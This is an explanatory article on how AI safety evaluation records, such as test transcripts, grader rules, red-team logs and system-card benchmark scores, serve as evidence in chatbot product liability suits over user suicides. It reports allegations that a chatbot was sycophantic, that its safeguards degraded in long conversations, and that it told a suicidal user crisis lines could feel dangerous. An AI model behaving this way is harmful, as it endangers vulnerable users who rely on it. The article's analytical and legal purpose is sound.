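# Evaluation results as evidence in AI product liability litigation

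## Test records, liability claims and the current lawsuits

Product liability law lets injured people claim money from the company that made or sold a product. American plaintiffs have long brought such claims over cars, drugs and power tools. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI. Families have since filed dozens of suits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, delusions and in some cases violence against others. OpenAI contests the claims.

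Much of the evidence in these disputes comes from the developers. A company that trains a large language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies, tests it for dangerous behaviour before release and usually afterwards. The tests consist of conversations, some of which resemble those a family later finds on a dead relative's phone, so a lawyer will want to know whether the company foresaw the harm. An *evaluation record* is any document or data that this testing produces, from the first prompt to the launch approval memo.

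### What testing leaves behind

The raw records are transcripts, which contain each test prompt, the model's output, and the settings of the run, such as the model version and any hidden instructions from the developer. Evaluation engineers generate thousands of transcripts, mostly by script, and people read only a sample. A grader then compares each output with a written rule and marks it pass or fail. The grader is often a second language model, and human reviewers check some of its marks. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule. Engineers run the same benchmark on each new version to find out whether a change has made the model worse.

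Red-teamers are staff, contractors or outside specialists who try to make the model misbehave. They rephrase requests, press the model and build up a story over many turns until they succeed or run out of time. Their red-team log records what they tried and what worked. The log is a poor basis for estimating how often the model misbehaves, because the attacks aren't chosen at random. But it may contain the most vivid evidence in the file, a record written by a named person before launch that the model did something harmful and how. The testers then usually write a report that ranks the problems by severity and proposes fixes.

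The safety or product team sends a launch memo (companies use various names for it) to the executives who approve a model's release. Its author has to summarize the tests, list the known problems and say which of them the company will accept. The developer publishes a system card with the model to report its safety tests and their results. Researchers draft the card, lawyers and communications staff may edit it, and it mostly contains totals and a few chosen examples. A developer may also keep a model snapshot, a stored copy of one exact version, on which an expert can run new tests years later.

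### How a transcript becomes a percentage

A hypothetical developer wants to know how its chatbot treats users who hint at suicide. The team writes 200 prompts and sets a rule that a reply passes if it gives no help with self-harm and points the user to a crisis line. Because the model's answers vary slightly, the team collects five replies per prompt, 1,000 in all. In one prompt, the user says that nothing is worth it any more and asks for help with a goodbye letter. One reply to this prompt warmly gives the crisis number and then drafts the letter. The automatic grader detects the number and passes the reply, which the spreadsheet records as a 1.

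The grader passes 962 replies and fails 38. Human reviewers reread the 38 and find eight of them harmless, which leaves 30 failures, so the system card shows a 97.0% pass rate for self-harm. The reviewers also reread 100 randomly chosen passes and find two bad ones, the letter among them. If that rate holds for all 962 passes, the grader missed about 19 failures and the better estimate is 95.1%. The 30 confirmed failures came from 18 of the 200 prompts, so the chatbot passed all five tries on only 91% of prompts. Twenty of the prompts were long conversations instead of single questions, and 15 of their 100 replies failed, a pass rate of 85%.

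All four figures describe the same test, but the system card reports only the highest. A mother whose son talked to the chatbot every night for months will want the 85% figure and the transcripts behind it. The developer can fairly answer that 20 prompts is a small sample and that its testers wrote them to be hard.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, gives an idea of the claims these suits usually make. It pleads design defect and failure to warn, each once as strict liability and once as negligence. It also brings claims under California's business code and its unfair competition law, and one for negligent undertaking, which means carelessly doing a protective job that one has taken on.

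Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, but the rule applies only to products, so the first question is whether a chatbot is a product. The plaintiff must then show a defect. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, not a mistake in making one unit. California plaintiffs can prove a design defect in either of two ways, which the state's Supreme Court set out in 1978 in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a case about a worker injured while operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground.

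The consumer-expectations test requires the plaintiff to show that the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, plead this test against OpenAI. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. It is unclear whether a case about a chatbot qualifies. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, which helps the plaintiffs, but few of those users could say how safe it should be after months of intimate conversation.

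Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff must first prove that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what the product would have lost. The *Barker* court shifted the burden because the manufacturer has most of the knowledge about alternatives and their cost. An AI developer that must justify its design will want to present its own tests, ideally comparisons between the version it released and versions with stronger safeguards. If it never ran any, the missing evidence weakens its case, because it carries the burden of proof.

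National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a difficulty in proving that a language model's design is defective. In an ordinary design case, an expert points to a part and proposes a better one, but no particular line of programming produces a particular sentence from a language model. The article cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know at a precise level why a model chooses the words it does. This is a serious obstacle for an expert who wants to name the faulty component, but much less of one for an expert who runs the same prompts through the chatbot with and without a safeguard, such as a rule that ends dangerous conversations, and compares the failure rates.

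For strict liability based on failure to warn, the plaintiff must show that the risk was known, or knowable from the best science of the time, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that the maker gave no adequate warning. For negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and inadequate testing can itself be negligent. The plaintiff bears the burden of proof throughout.

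Each of these claims also requires proof of causation. California jurors decide whether the defect or the careless act was a substantial factor in the harm. The plaintiff must show that chatbots can worsen a suicidal crisis and must also prove specific causation, meaning that this chatbot did so for this person. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend on specific causation in each case. Finally, the plaintiff must prove damages, the monetary value of the loss.

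| Element | What the plaintiff must show | Records that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The claim concerns a product and its design | Test plans that treat memory, tone or age checks as separate features |
| Design defect (consumer expectations) | The chatbot was less safe than ordinary users expect | System card; transcripts of tests that imitate everyday use |
| Design defect (risk-benefit) | The design caused the injury; the developer must then justify the design | Benchmark scores with and without a safeguard; launch memo on cost and delay |
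| Failure to warn | The risk was known or knowable, and users got no adequate warning | Red-team logs from before the injury, read beside the system card |
| Negligence | The developer took less care than a reasonable one would have | Test schedules, lists of skipped tests, launch memo |
| Causation | The defect or careless act was a substantial factor in this injury | New tests on the model snapshot, read beside the user's own chat history |
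| Damages | The size of the loss | Almost none, except for punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct |

### The stages of a civil case

The plaintiff files a complaint setting out the alleged facts and legal claims. The defendant can challenge its legal basis, by a demurrer in California's courts or a motion to dismiss in federal court, and the judge assumes the alleged facts are true when deciding that challenge. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Most internal evaluation records that are ever disclosed are disclosed at this stage. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. At trial, the jurors hear the evidence the judge admits and give a verdict. The loser can appeal, though many cases settle earlier.

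### Is a chatbot a product?

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal court in Florida decided in May 2025 on a motion to dismiss. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service, but the court treated the app as a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims because they concerned specific design features. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the holding covers defects in the app's design but not the ideas and expressions within it. That line is hard to draw for a language model, because sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user, is plausibly a design feature but exists only in the model's words.

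The court let most of the suit go forward, including the wrongful-death and deceptive-practices claims, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). It also said it was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In July 2025 it refused to certify an early appeal, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. So the most cited decision on the subject is one trial court's ruling on the pleadings under Florida law, and it does not bind any judge in California.

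The closest California precedents concern social media, and they conflict. National Law Review compares two decisions from 2023. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms*, a state court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" and dismissed a negligent-design claim. A federal court in California declined to classify whole platforms and examined each disputed function separately. In the state's coordinated social media litigation, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product claims in October 2023 but let the negligence claims proceed. The OpenAI plaintiffs could therefore lose the argument about products and still get to a jury.

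Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a practitioners' guide, treats *Garcia* as extending the function-by-function approach from social media to standalone AI systems. Google argues instead that product liability is not suited to a chatbot's changing outputs, in a May 2026 motion summarised in Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The motion was filed in a suit by Joel Gavalas, whose son died by suicide after using Google's chatbot Gemini. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* responds to the allegations by saying that the company built Gemini not to suggest self-harm and that its models "generally perform well in these types of challenging conversations", and a plaintiff's lawyer will ask for the evaluation scores behind that claim.

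The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### The lawsuits now under way

California allows one judge to handle similar suits from different counties in a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding. In November 2025, lawyers for seven sets of plaintiffs requested one for eight suits against OpenAI. Five of the suits concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The petition alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, and that features such as persistent memory, imitation of human empathy and heightened sycophancy fostered psychological dependency.

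OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted the petition, which by then covered twelve cases, and halted motions over discovery and pleadings until a coordination judge took over (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431, is now before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco.

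At a hearing on 24 July, the plaintiffs' lawyers spoke of about two dozen suits and expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Schulman soon approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), which describes the question of whether ChatGPT is a product as central to the litigation. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service in its filings, and the families answer that they are suing over design choices. Judge Schulman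 does not appear to have ruled on the question or set a trial date.

Coordinating the cases can let many families use a single set of evaluation records. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* says the coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI launched in May 2024. Tests of that model are therefore common evidence, although each family must prove causation for itself. The same records may not be enough for the newer suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His father alleges that the chatbot romanticised death. If a later model wrote those replies, the family will need that model's records.

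Other suits are proceeding outside the San Francisco case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal wrongful-death case against OpenAI over two deaths, reasoning that the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims. Seven more federal suits followed that month over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Michigan Public (2026), the families allege that OpenAI gave the shooter a defective product and failed to alert the authorities after flagging the account. OpenAI has said that the account's activity did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according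 to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida itself sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states sued on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

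## Writing a complaint from published test results

A family that sues an AI developer has to allege how the company tested its model, even though the family has not yet seen any of the test files. It has the user's chat history, but for the rest its lawyers depend on system cards, company blog posts, remarks by former employees, newspaper reports and, since the spring of 2026, testimony from an unrelated trial.

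California law allows a plaintiff to base a complaint on published test results. The complaint must state the facts that make up the claim, but the plaintiff may allege matters outside personal knowledge "on information and belief" if some information gives reason to believe them, a rule the California Supreme Court restated in *Doe v. City of Los Angeles* (2007). The lawyer who signs the complaint certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that evidence supports its factual claims or, for claims the complaint identifies as still needing evidence, that discovery will probably provide it. A judge can penalise a lawyer who signs without that basis. Federal judges also ask whether the alleged facts make the claim plausible, and they accept allegations on information and belief more readily when only the defendant has the facts, as an AI developer does with its test logs.

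On a demurrer, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, but not the conclusions the lawyer draws from them. For example, the judge would accept an allegation that a model scored 73.5 percent on a certain test, but the allegation that the developer manufactured an illusion of safety is a conclusion that needs supporting facts.

### The testing allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine v. OpenAI*, written for the parents of Adam Raine, shows the method in detail. The complaint's opening paragraph pleads everything beyond the parents' own knowledge on information and belief. The allegations about testing are mainly in paragraphs 96 to 114 and 124. They draw on press reports, former employees, the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI's blog post of 26 August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most*.

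| Paragraphs | Allegation | Public basis | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96–98 | OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week, and its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more | Unnamed reports; an unnamed employee | Which tests had only a week |
| 99 | Testing was "squeezed" | A remark by the team that tests for catastrophic risks | Whether self-harm tests suffered too |
| 100–102 | Safety researchers resigned or complained of rushed work | Public statements by named former staff | What they knew about self-harm tests |
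| 109–111 | GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single prompts and 73.5 percent in longer dialogues | GPT-5 system card | Why the scores differ |
| 112–114 | OpenAI knew that safeguards weaken in long conversations | Blog post of 26 August 2025 | When OpenAI learned it |
| 124 | Internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises | None named | Whether such data exist |

Paragraph 124 is the clearest example of pleading on information and belief. It describes the contents of "internal reports and testing data" that the family's lawyers had no apparent way to read, and it gives no figures, dates or document titles. Its main use is later, as an outline for a discovery request.

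The allegation about the week of testing has more support. According to Edelson PC, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, learned that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May. An unnamed employee later said that the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". But the only team the firm identifies as short of time, the preparedness team, looks for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. A rushed week there would be some evidence of the company's habits but little evidence of how anyone tested replies to a suicidal teenager.

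OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, and that self-harm was among the subjects they covered. Some outside testing had therefore begun about two months before the launch. This helps OpenAI only in part, because the work continued for weeks after the public release and concentrated on the new voice feature. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers tried self-harm prompts or how long their conversations were. The one-week figure may be right for the catastrophic-risk tests but wrong for testing as a whole, so a complaint that specifies which tests the figure covers is much harder to rebut.

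### What the 26.5-point gap can bear

Edelson PC's most original use of a system card is its comparison of two GPT-4o scores. In a single-prompt test, engineers send the model one harmful request and record its answer. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on such tests in the category "self-harm/instructions" and 73.5 percent on tests made of multi-turn dialogues. The firm infers that OpenAI had checked the model's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts", although it had designed the product for long conversations.

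Three weeks before the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) had introduced two such test sets side by side. Its description of the multi-turn set contains, word for word, the phrase that Edelson PC quotes from the GPT-5 card, so these are almost certainly the same sets. Both cover several languages. Both use a metric called "not_unsafe", the share of outputs in which a grading model finds no breach of OpenAI's policy. (The complaint presents the scores as success in "identifying" self-harm content, which is a different skill.)

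The sets differ in difficulty as well as in the number of turns. OpenAI describes the older one, the standard set, as relatively saturated, meaning that recent models pass nearly every item, so the score no longer separates a safer model from a less safe one. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations meant to represent real ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI deliberately made it harder and says in the card that readers should expect lower scores.

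They also differ in how their cases were selected. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) describes all the Production Benchmarks as deliberately challenging and says that staff built tests around cases in which existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". That remark refers most directly to two new parts of the set, on mental health and emotional reliance, and it is unclear whether the self-harm part was built the same way. OpenAI's warning that error rates do not represent average traffic applies to the whole set.

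Selection of this kind can greatly change a score. If a model handles 99 of every 100 self-harm conversations properly, and a test contains only conversations like the hundredth, the model will score close to zero. OpenAI hasn't published how many of GPT-4o's own failures went into the self-harm set.

The 26.5-point difference combines the effect of longer conversations with the effects of harder requests and a possibly slanted sample. To separate the first effect from the other two, an engineer could take the last request from each hard conversation, rewrite it so that it makes sense alone, and send it to GPT-4o as a single prompt. If the model then scored 80 percent, the choice of requests would explain 20 points and the conversation at most 6.5. If it scored 98 percent, the conversation would explain nearly all of the difference, and the family's theory would look strong. OpenAI may have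 run such a test, and the results would be an obvious thing to request in discovery.

Comparing models on the harder set is more useful to the family than comparing results between the two sets. In the July card, ChatGPT agent scored 94.7 percent on self-harm instructions and o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, scored 89.4 percent. If the set stayed the same until August, GPT-4o failed two and a half times as often as o3 and five times as often as ChatGPT agent. Difficulty can't explain those differences, because all three models would have been tested on the same conversations, but selection might if engineers drew the cases mainly from GPT-4o's failures.

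The figure therefore supports a narrower allegation than the one in the complaint. By August 2025 OpenAI had measured GPT-4o producing disallowed self-harm content in about a quarter of a set of difficult conversations, while its older test showed no failures. This is a serious finding, but it does not show the failure rate in ordinary use (a later section covers the statistics) or what OpenAI knew before Adam died on 11 April 2025.

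It also doesn't show that OpenAI relied on single prompts before then. The 2024 red-teamers held multi-turn conversations in three of their four phases. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, released with the model in February 2025, lists a second, harder set of refusal tests and another drawn from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Red-teaming doesn't produce a pass rate, and the WildChat conversations may not have been long, but these documents still don't support the phrase "almost entirely".

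### The August 2025 blog post

OpenAI published its post on 26 August, the day the Raines sued, according to the court's stamp on their original *Complaint* (2025). In the post, the company explains that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, it says, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long period it may offer an answer that breaks its rules.

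For a plaintiff, this is better evidence than the 26.5-point gap because the developer itself links the failure to length. The example is also close to what the Raines allege. Its weakness is that OpenAI doesn't say when it learned of the problem. OpenAI writes only that it has "learned over time" that the safeguards can fail this way, which could mean 2023 or the month before the post. Edelson PC handles this properly at first, by pleading that OpenAI discovered the flaw either in the shortened testing before launch or in the months afterwards. Lawyers may plead alternatives when they don't know which is true. But for a failure-to-warn claim based on actual knowledge, the family must show that OpenAI knew before April 2025, and the post doesn't establish that.

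Elsewhere the firm overstates what OpenAI's post says. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged that people actually use the product in multi-turn conversations, but the post describes short exchanges as "common". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted the flaw only after the lawsuit had exposed the single-prompt testing. That order of events is hard to establish because both documents appeared on the same day. OpenAI says it had planned to write more after its next major update but published the post early because of "recent heartbreaking cases". The suit, or advance word of it, may still have been the reason.

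In a sentence of the post that has had less attention, OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced "non-ideal" responses in mental-health emergencies by more than 25 percent compared with GPT-4o. A plaintiff could plead this as a sign that a safer design was feasible, subject to the rules on later improvements that apply at trial. The figure is to be used with care because OpenAI gives neither GPT-4o's rate nor the test.

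### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

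OpenAI also pleads misuse. In its filing, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*, it argues that if anything can count as a cause, the harm came at least partly from Adam's "unauthorised" or "unforeseeable" use of ChatGPT. The terms of use forbade asking for advice about self-harm.

The causation defence is the stronger of the two, and no benchmark score can rebut it. The hundred referrals to help were made to this user, whereas the 73.5 percent comes from other conversations. Both can be true, however, because a chatbot can give the hotline number a hundred times and still give dangerous advice the next time, which is roughly the pattern OpenAI described in August. The public test records support the family's case on foreseeability. A company that had red-teamers try self-harm prompts in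 2024, and that by its own account had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse self-harm instructions, will struggle to call such use unforeseeable.

No judge appears to have ruled on whether the testing allegations are sufficient. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

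### Carrier v. OpenAI and the later complaints

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued in San Francisco in June 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, written with two other firms, repeats the allegation about the week of testing but supports it differently, with no benchmark score in its statement of facts.

The complaint cites witnesses instead of scores. That spring, former OpenAI insiders had testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's case against the company and its chief executive. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that Altman launched GPT-4 Turbo without review by the company's Deployment Safety Board. Named people testifying under oath are better sources than an anonymous remark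 about a party. But GPT-4 Turbo is not the model Alice used, and the testimony shows at most a habit of bypassing review.

Tech Justice Law also contrasts the alleged single week of testing with the more than six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4, and quotes a tester who called the reduction "reckless". The source is an April 2025 Financial Times article. OpenAI's lawyers will surely point out that it appeared eleven months after GPT-4o's launch and dealt mainly with the time testers were getting for newer models, including o3.

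The more interesting evidence in *Carrier* comes from the chats, which span several versions of the product. In March 2024, before GPT-4o existed, Alice asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT suggested a helpline, therapy and a safety plan. In the summer of 2025, when she objected to crisis lines, GPT-4o allegedly agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" and dropped the subject. This amounts to a small before-and-after test on the person whose injury is at issue, though an uncontrolled one, because her state and her questions had also changed. According to the complaint itself, GPT-4o sometimes responded appropriately, and even gave her the crisis number the day before she died. An expert could send the same messages to both models.

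The lawyers also cite OpenAI's August post, but to show that the company could flag dangerous conversations and pass them to trained reviewers or even the police. The post describes that procedure for threats against other people, and OpenAI said there that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, for privacy reasons. A second post, published on 29 April 2025, two months before Alice's death, helps the lawyers more. In it, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had "skewed towards" replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", and that it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve. OpenAI was explaining an update it had already withdrawn, so the admission may not extend to the version Alice used in July. Still, unlike the Raines' evidence, the post was published before the death.

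Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, sued in the same month as Carrier. His complaint and the Raines' show how lawyers state an allegation with more certainty as they reuse it. In the Raines' complaint, Edelson PC wrote that OpenAI compressed months of evaluation into one week "according to reports". Tech Justice Law Project and its co-counsel state the one-week evaluation as fact in the opening pages of both the *Lines* and *Carrier* complaints.

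It is unclear why the *Carrier* lawyers left out the 73.5 percent, though they may have preferred live witnesses or read OpenAI's October caveats. Plaintiffs whose relatives used later models will have much stronger material. In the October addendum, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, scores 27.3 percent on the new mental-health tests, and the version of 3 October scores 92.6 percent. Both versions took the same tests, so difficulty can't explain the change, and seven weeks is a short time to find a fix. The first score is low partly because staff chose cases that existing models had handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* reports that, for *GPT-5.3 Instant* and later models, OpenAI also simulated extended conversations about mental health and self-harm. Those tests are much closer to the months of nightly chats that families describe.

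### Common errors

**Quoting a score without its test set.** The August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scores 80.5 percent on self-harm instructions in the October addendum. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card*, the same version scores 85.8 percent under the same label, and its emotional reliance score rises from 50.7 to 68.8 percent. Because both documents report on the same version of the model, the test, the grading or the sampling must have changed. OpenAI had warned in October that the newest tests might evolve. A complaint should give each score with its metric, the name of the test set, and the title and date of the document. It should not subtract a score in one card from a score in another without checking that the tests match.

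**Citing a test of another version.** "GPT-4o" was a series of models, which OpenAI updated in November 2024, in January 2025 and repeatedly that spring and summer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* notes that its comparison figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from the figures published at launch. If OpenAI followed that practice in August 2025, the 73.5 percent score came from a version of GPT-4o that Adam Raine never used. His family shouldn't present the score as a measurement of the version he used, but they can still plead it as evidence about the design the versions shared, and demand tests of the version running in April 2025.

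**A missing result does not prove that no test was run.** The GPT-4o system card focuses on voice. OpenAI says in a footnote that it also evaluated text and images and found no new risks beyond those in its earlier cards. A reader who finds no score for long text conversations about suicide can't tell whether OpenAI skipped that test, passed it, or withheld a bad result. A skipped test would support a negligence claim, while a withheld bad result would support a failure-to-warn claim and perhaps punitive damages. The safe course is to plead as a fact that no score was published, and then to plead on information and belief, in the alternative, that the company either did not run the test or did not disclose the result.

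## Obtaining internal test records from a developer

A family that has based its complaint on system cards and news reports can use discovery to seek the test records from the developer and from outsiders who hold copies. So far, most rulings on AI companies' data come from copyright suits over training data and chat logs. In the ChatGPT injury cases, one federal judge has ordered the release of a user's conversations, but no court appears to have ordered OpenAI to hand over its safety tests.

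### The duty to preserve

A company must keep relevant evidence from the time it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a case about overwritten school video, California's Court of Appeal held that a suit is reasonably foreseeable when it is probable or likely to arise from an event, not merely possible. An AI developer may not learn of a particular death until a lawyer's letter arrives. But suits over the same model involve the same test records, so the Raines' suit of August 2025 gave OpenAI reason to keep its tests of GPT-4o for later plaintiffs, including those it had not yet heard of.

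The company's lawyers then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop routine deletion. Evaluation files are easy to miss because engineers may treat transcripts as temporary files that the next run overwrites, and testers may discuss failures in a chat channel where messages are automatically deleted every few months. A good hold lists those places by name and also covers contractors' copies.

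Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets federal judges act when a company loses electronic data it should have kept, because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and other discovery cannot replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the data were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it, only after finding that the company intended to keep the evidence from the other side.

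California judges have more penalties available and can fine a party, treat a disputed fact as established, exclude evidence or end the case. A statute protects companies that lose data through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system, but the *Victor Valley* court held that this protection ends once a suit is reasonably foreseeable. Under section 413 of the state's Evidence Code, jurors may also draw conclusions from a party's wilful suppression of evidence.

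A plaintiff who fears deletion can ask for a preservation order. News publishers, including The New York Times, are suing OpenAI in Manhattan for copyright infringement, and they complained that it was still deleting ChatGPT conversations. An order by Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, required the company from 13 May 2025 to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to reconsider. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Judge Stein refused, finding it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Similar reasoning could apply in an injury case, because a suicidal teenager may delete chats to hide them from a parent. The duty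 to keep new conversations ended that September, but the order shows that a court can require broad preservation even when it reduces the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the suit.

### Why a retired model has to be kept

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users lost access to the model, but the company may well still have the model's files. If OpenAI deleted them, an expert could still read old transcripts but could not run new prompts. Nobody could find out how the model would have answered Adam Raine's messages with a stronger safeguard, or whether it failed as often in ordinary conversations as in the hard ones OpenAI chose for its tests.

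No one could rebuild a lost snapshot either. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and the values they take in training depend on random starting values and the order of the data. Retraining on the same data would produce a similar model, but it would answer some prompts differently. Under Rule 37(e), a lost snapshot is about as clear a case as there can be of data that no other discovery can replace.

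The hold has to cover the weights of each version of GPT-4o that served a plaintiff, along with the hidden instructions, what the product remembered about the user, the filters that could block an answer, and the settings that control how much the wording varies between tries. ChatGPT's replies depended on all of these. Storage is a weak excuse for deletion, since even a very large model fits on a few hard drives. The developer only has to keep what it would need to start the model again. It can fairly object to keeping an old model running, which ties up expensive chips and engineers' time.

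### A model request for self-harm tests

In federal court, a document request must describe the requested items with "reasonable particularity," and California's rule is much the same. A request for "all safety testing" invites an objection and is harder to enforce than a narrower one. The draft below covers one harm category, suicide and self-injury. "Covered Version" means each version of the model that served the user, and each version the developer tested when deciding to release or update the model. The request should give start and end dates.

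| Draft wording | What it adds | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All prompts on suicide or self-injury that anyone ran on a Covered Version in testing, and documents showing how staff chose them | What the developer thought to test, and whether it favoured known failures | Moderate: the prompts lose value once outsiders know them, and some may come from real users |
| 2. The full transcript of every such test, with date, version and settings | Bad replies that received a pass; the turn at which a conversation went wrong | Moderate: volume and user privacy |
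| 3. The grading rules, the grader model's instructions, and all human corrections | What a "pass" meant; a way to recompute the score | Low |
| 4. Access to a snapshot of each Covered Version, for testing under an agreed protocol | New tests, including the user's own messages | Very strong: theft of the weights, cost of running them |
| 5. The system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) and the memory and filter settings in force on the user's dates | Conditions close to what the user met | Moderate: trade secrets |
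| 6. Records of runs that staff stopped, repeated, discarded or left out of a report, with the reasons | Whether the published score was the best of several | Strong: "those runs were only bugs" |
| 7. Documents recommending, approving or questioning release, including drafts and chat messages | Which risks the decision-makers knew of and accepted | Very strong: privilege |
| 8. Documents showing what the developer did about each reported failure | Whether anyone fixed the problem, and how long that took | Strong: privilege, and the rules on later repairs |

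The third item, the grader's instructions, is easy for the developer to produce and can change the result considerably. In the earlier example of the goodbye letter, the grader passed a reply because it contained a crisis number. A plaintiff with only the transcripts would see that the reply was bad, but would need the instructions to show that the test was built to miss it.

Developers sometimes discard a run for innocent reasons, such as a script crashing or an engineer testing the wrong model. The sixth item therefore covers the reasons for discarding runs as well as the runs themselves. A note such as "timeout, rerun", written at the time, can help show that the reason was innocent. If a developer ran the same benchmark four times and included only the highest score in the launch memo, the records of the other three scores are among the most useful documents in the case.

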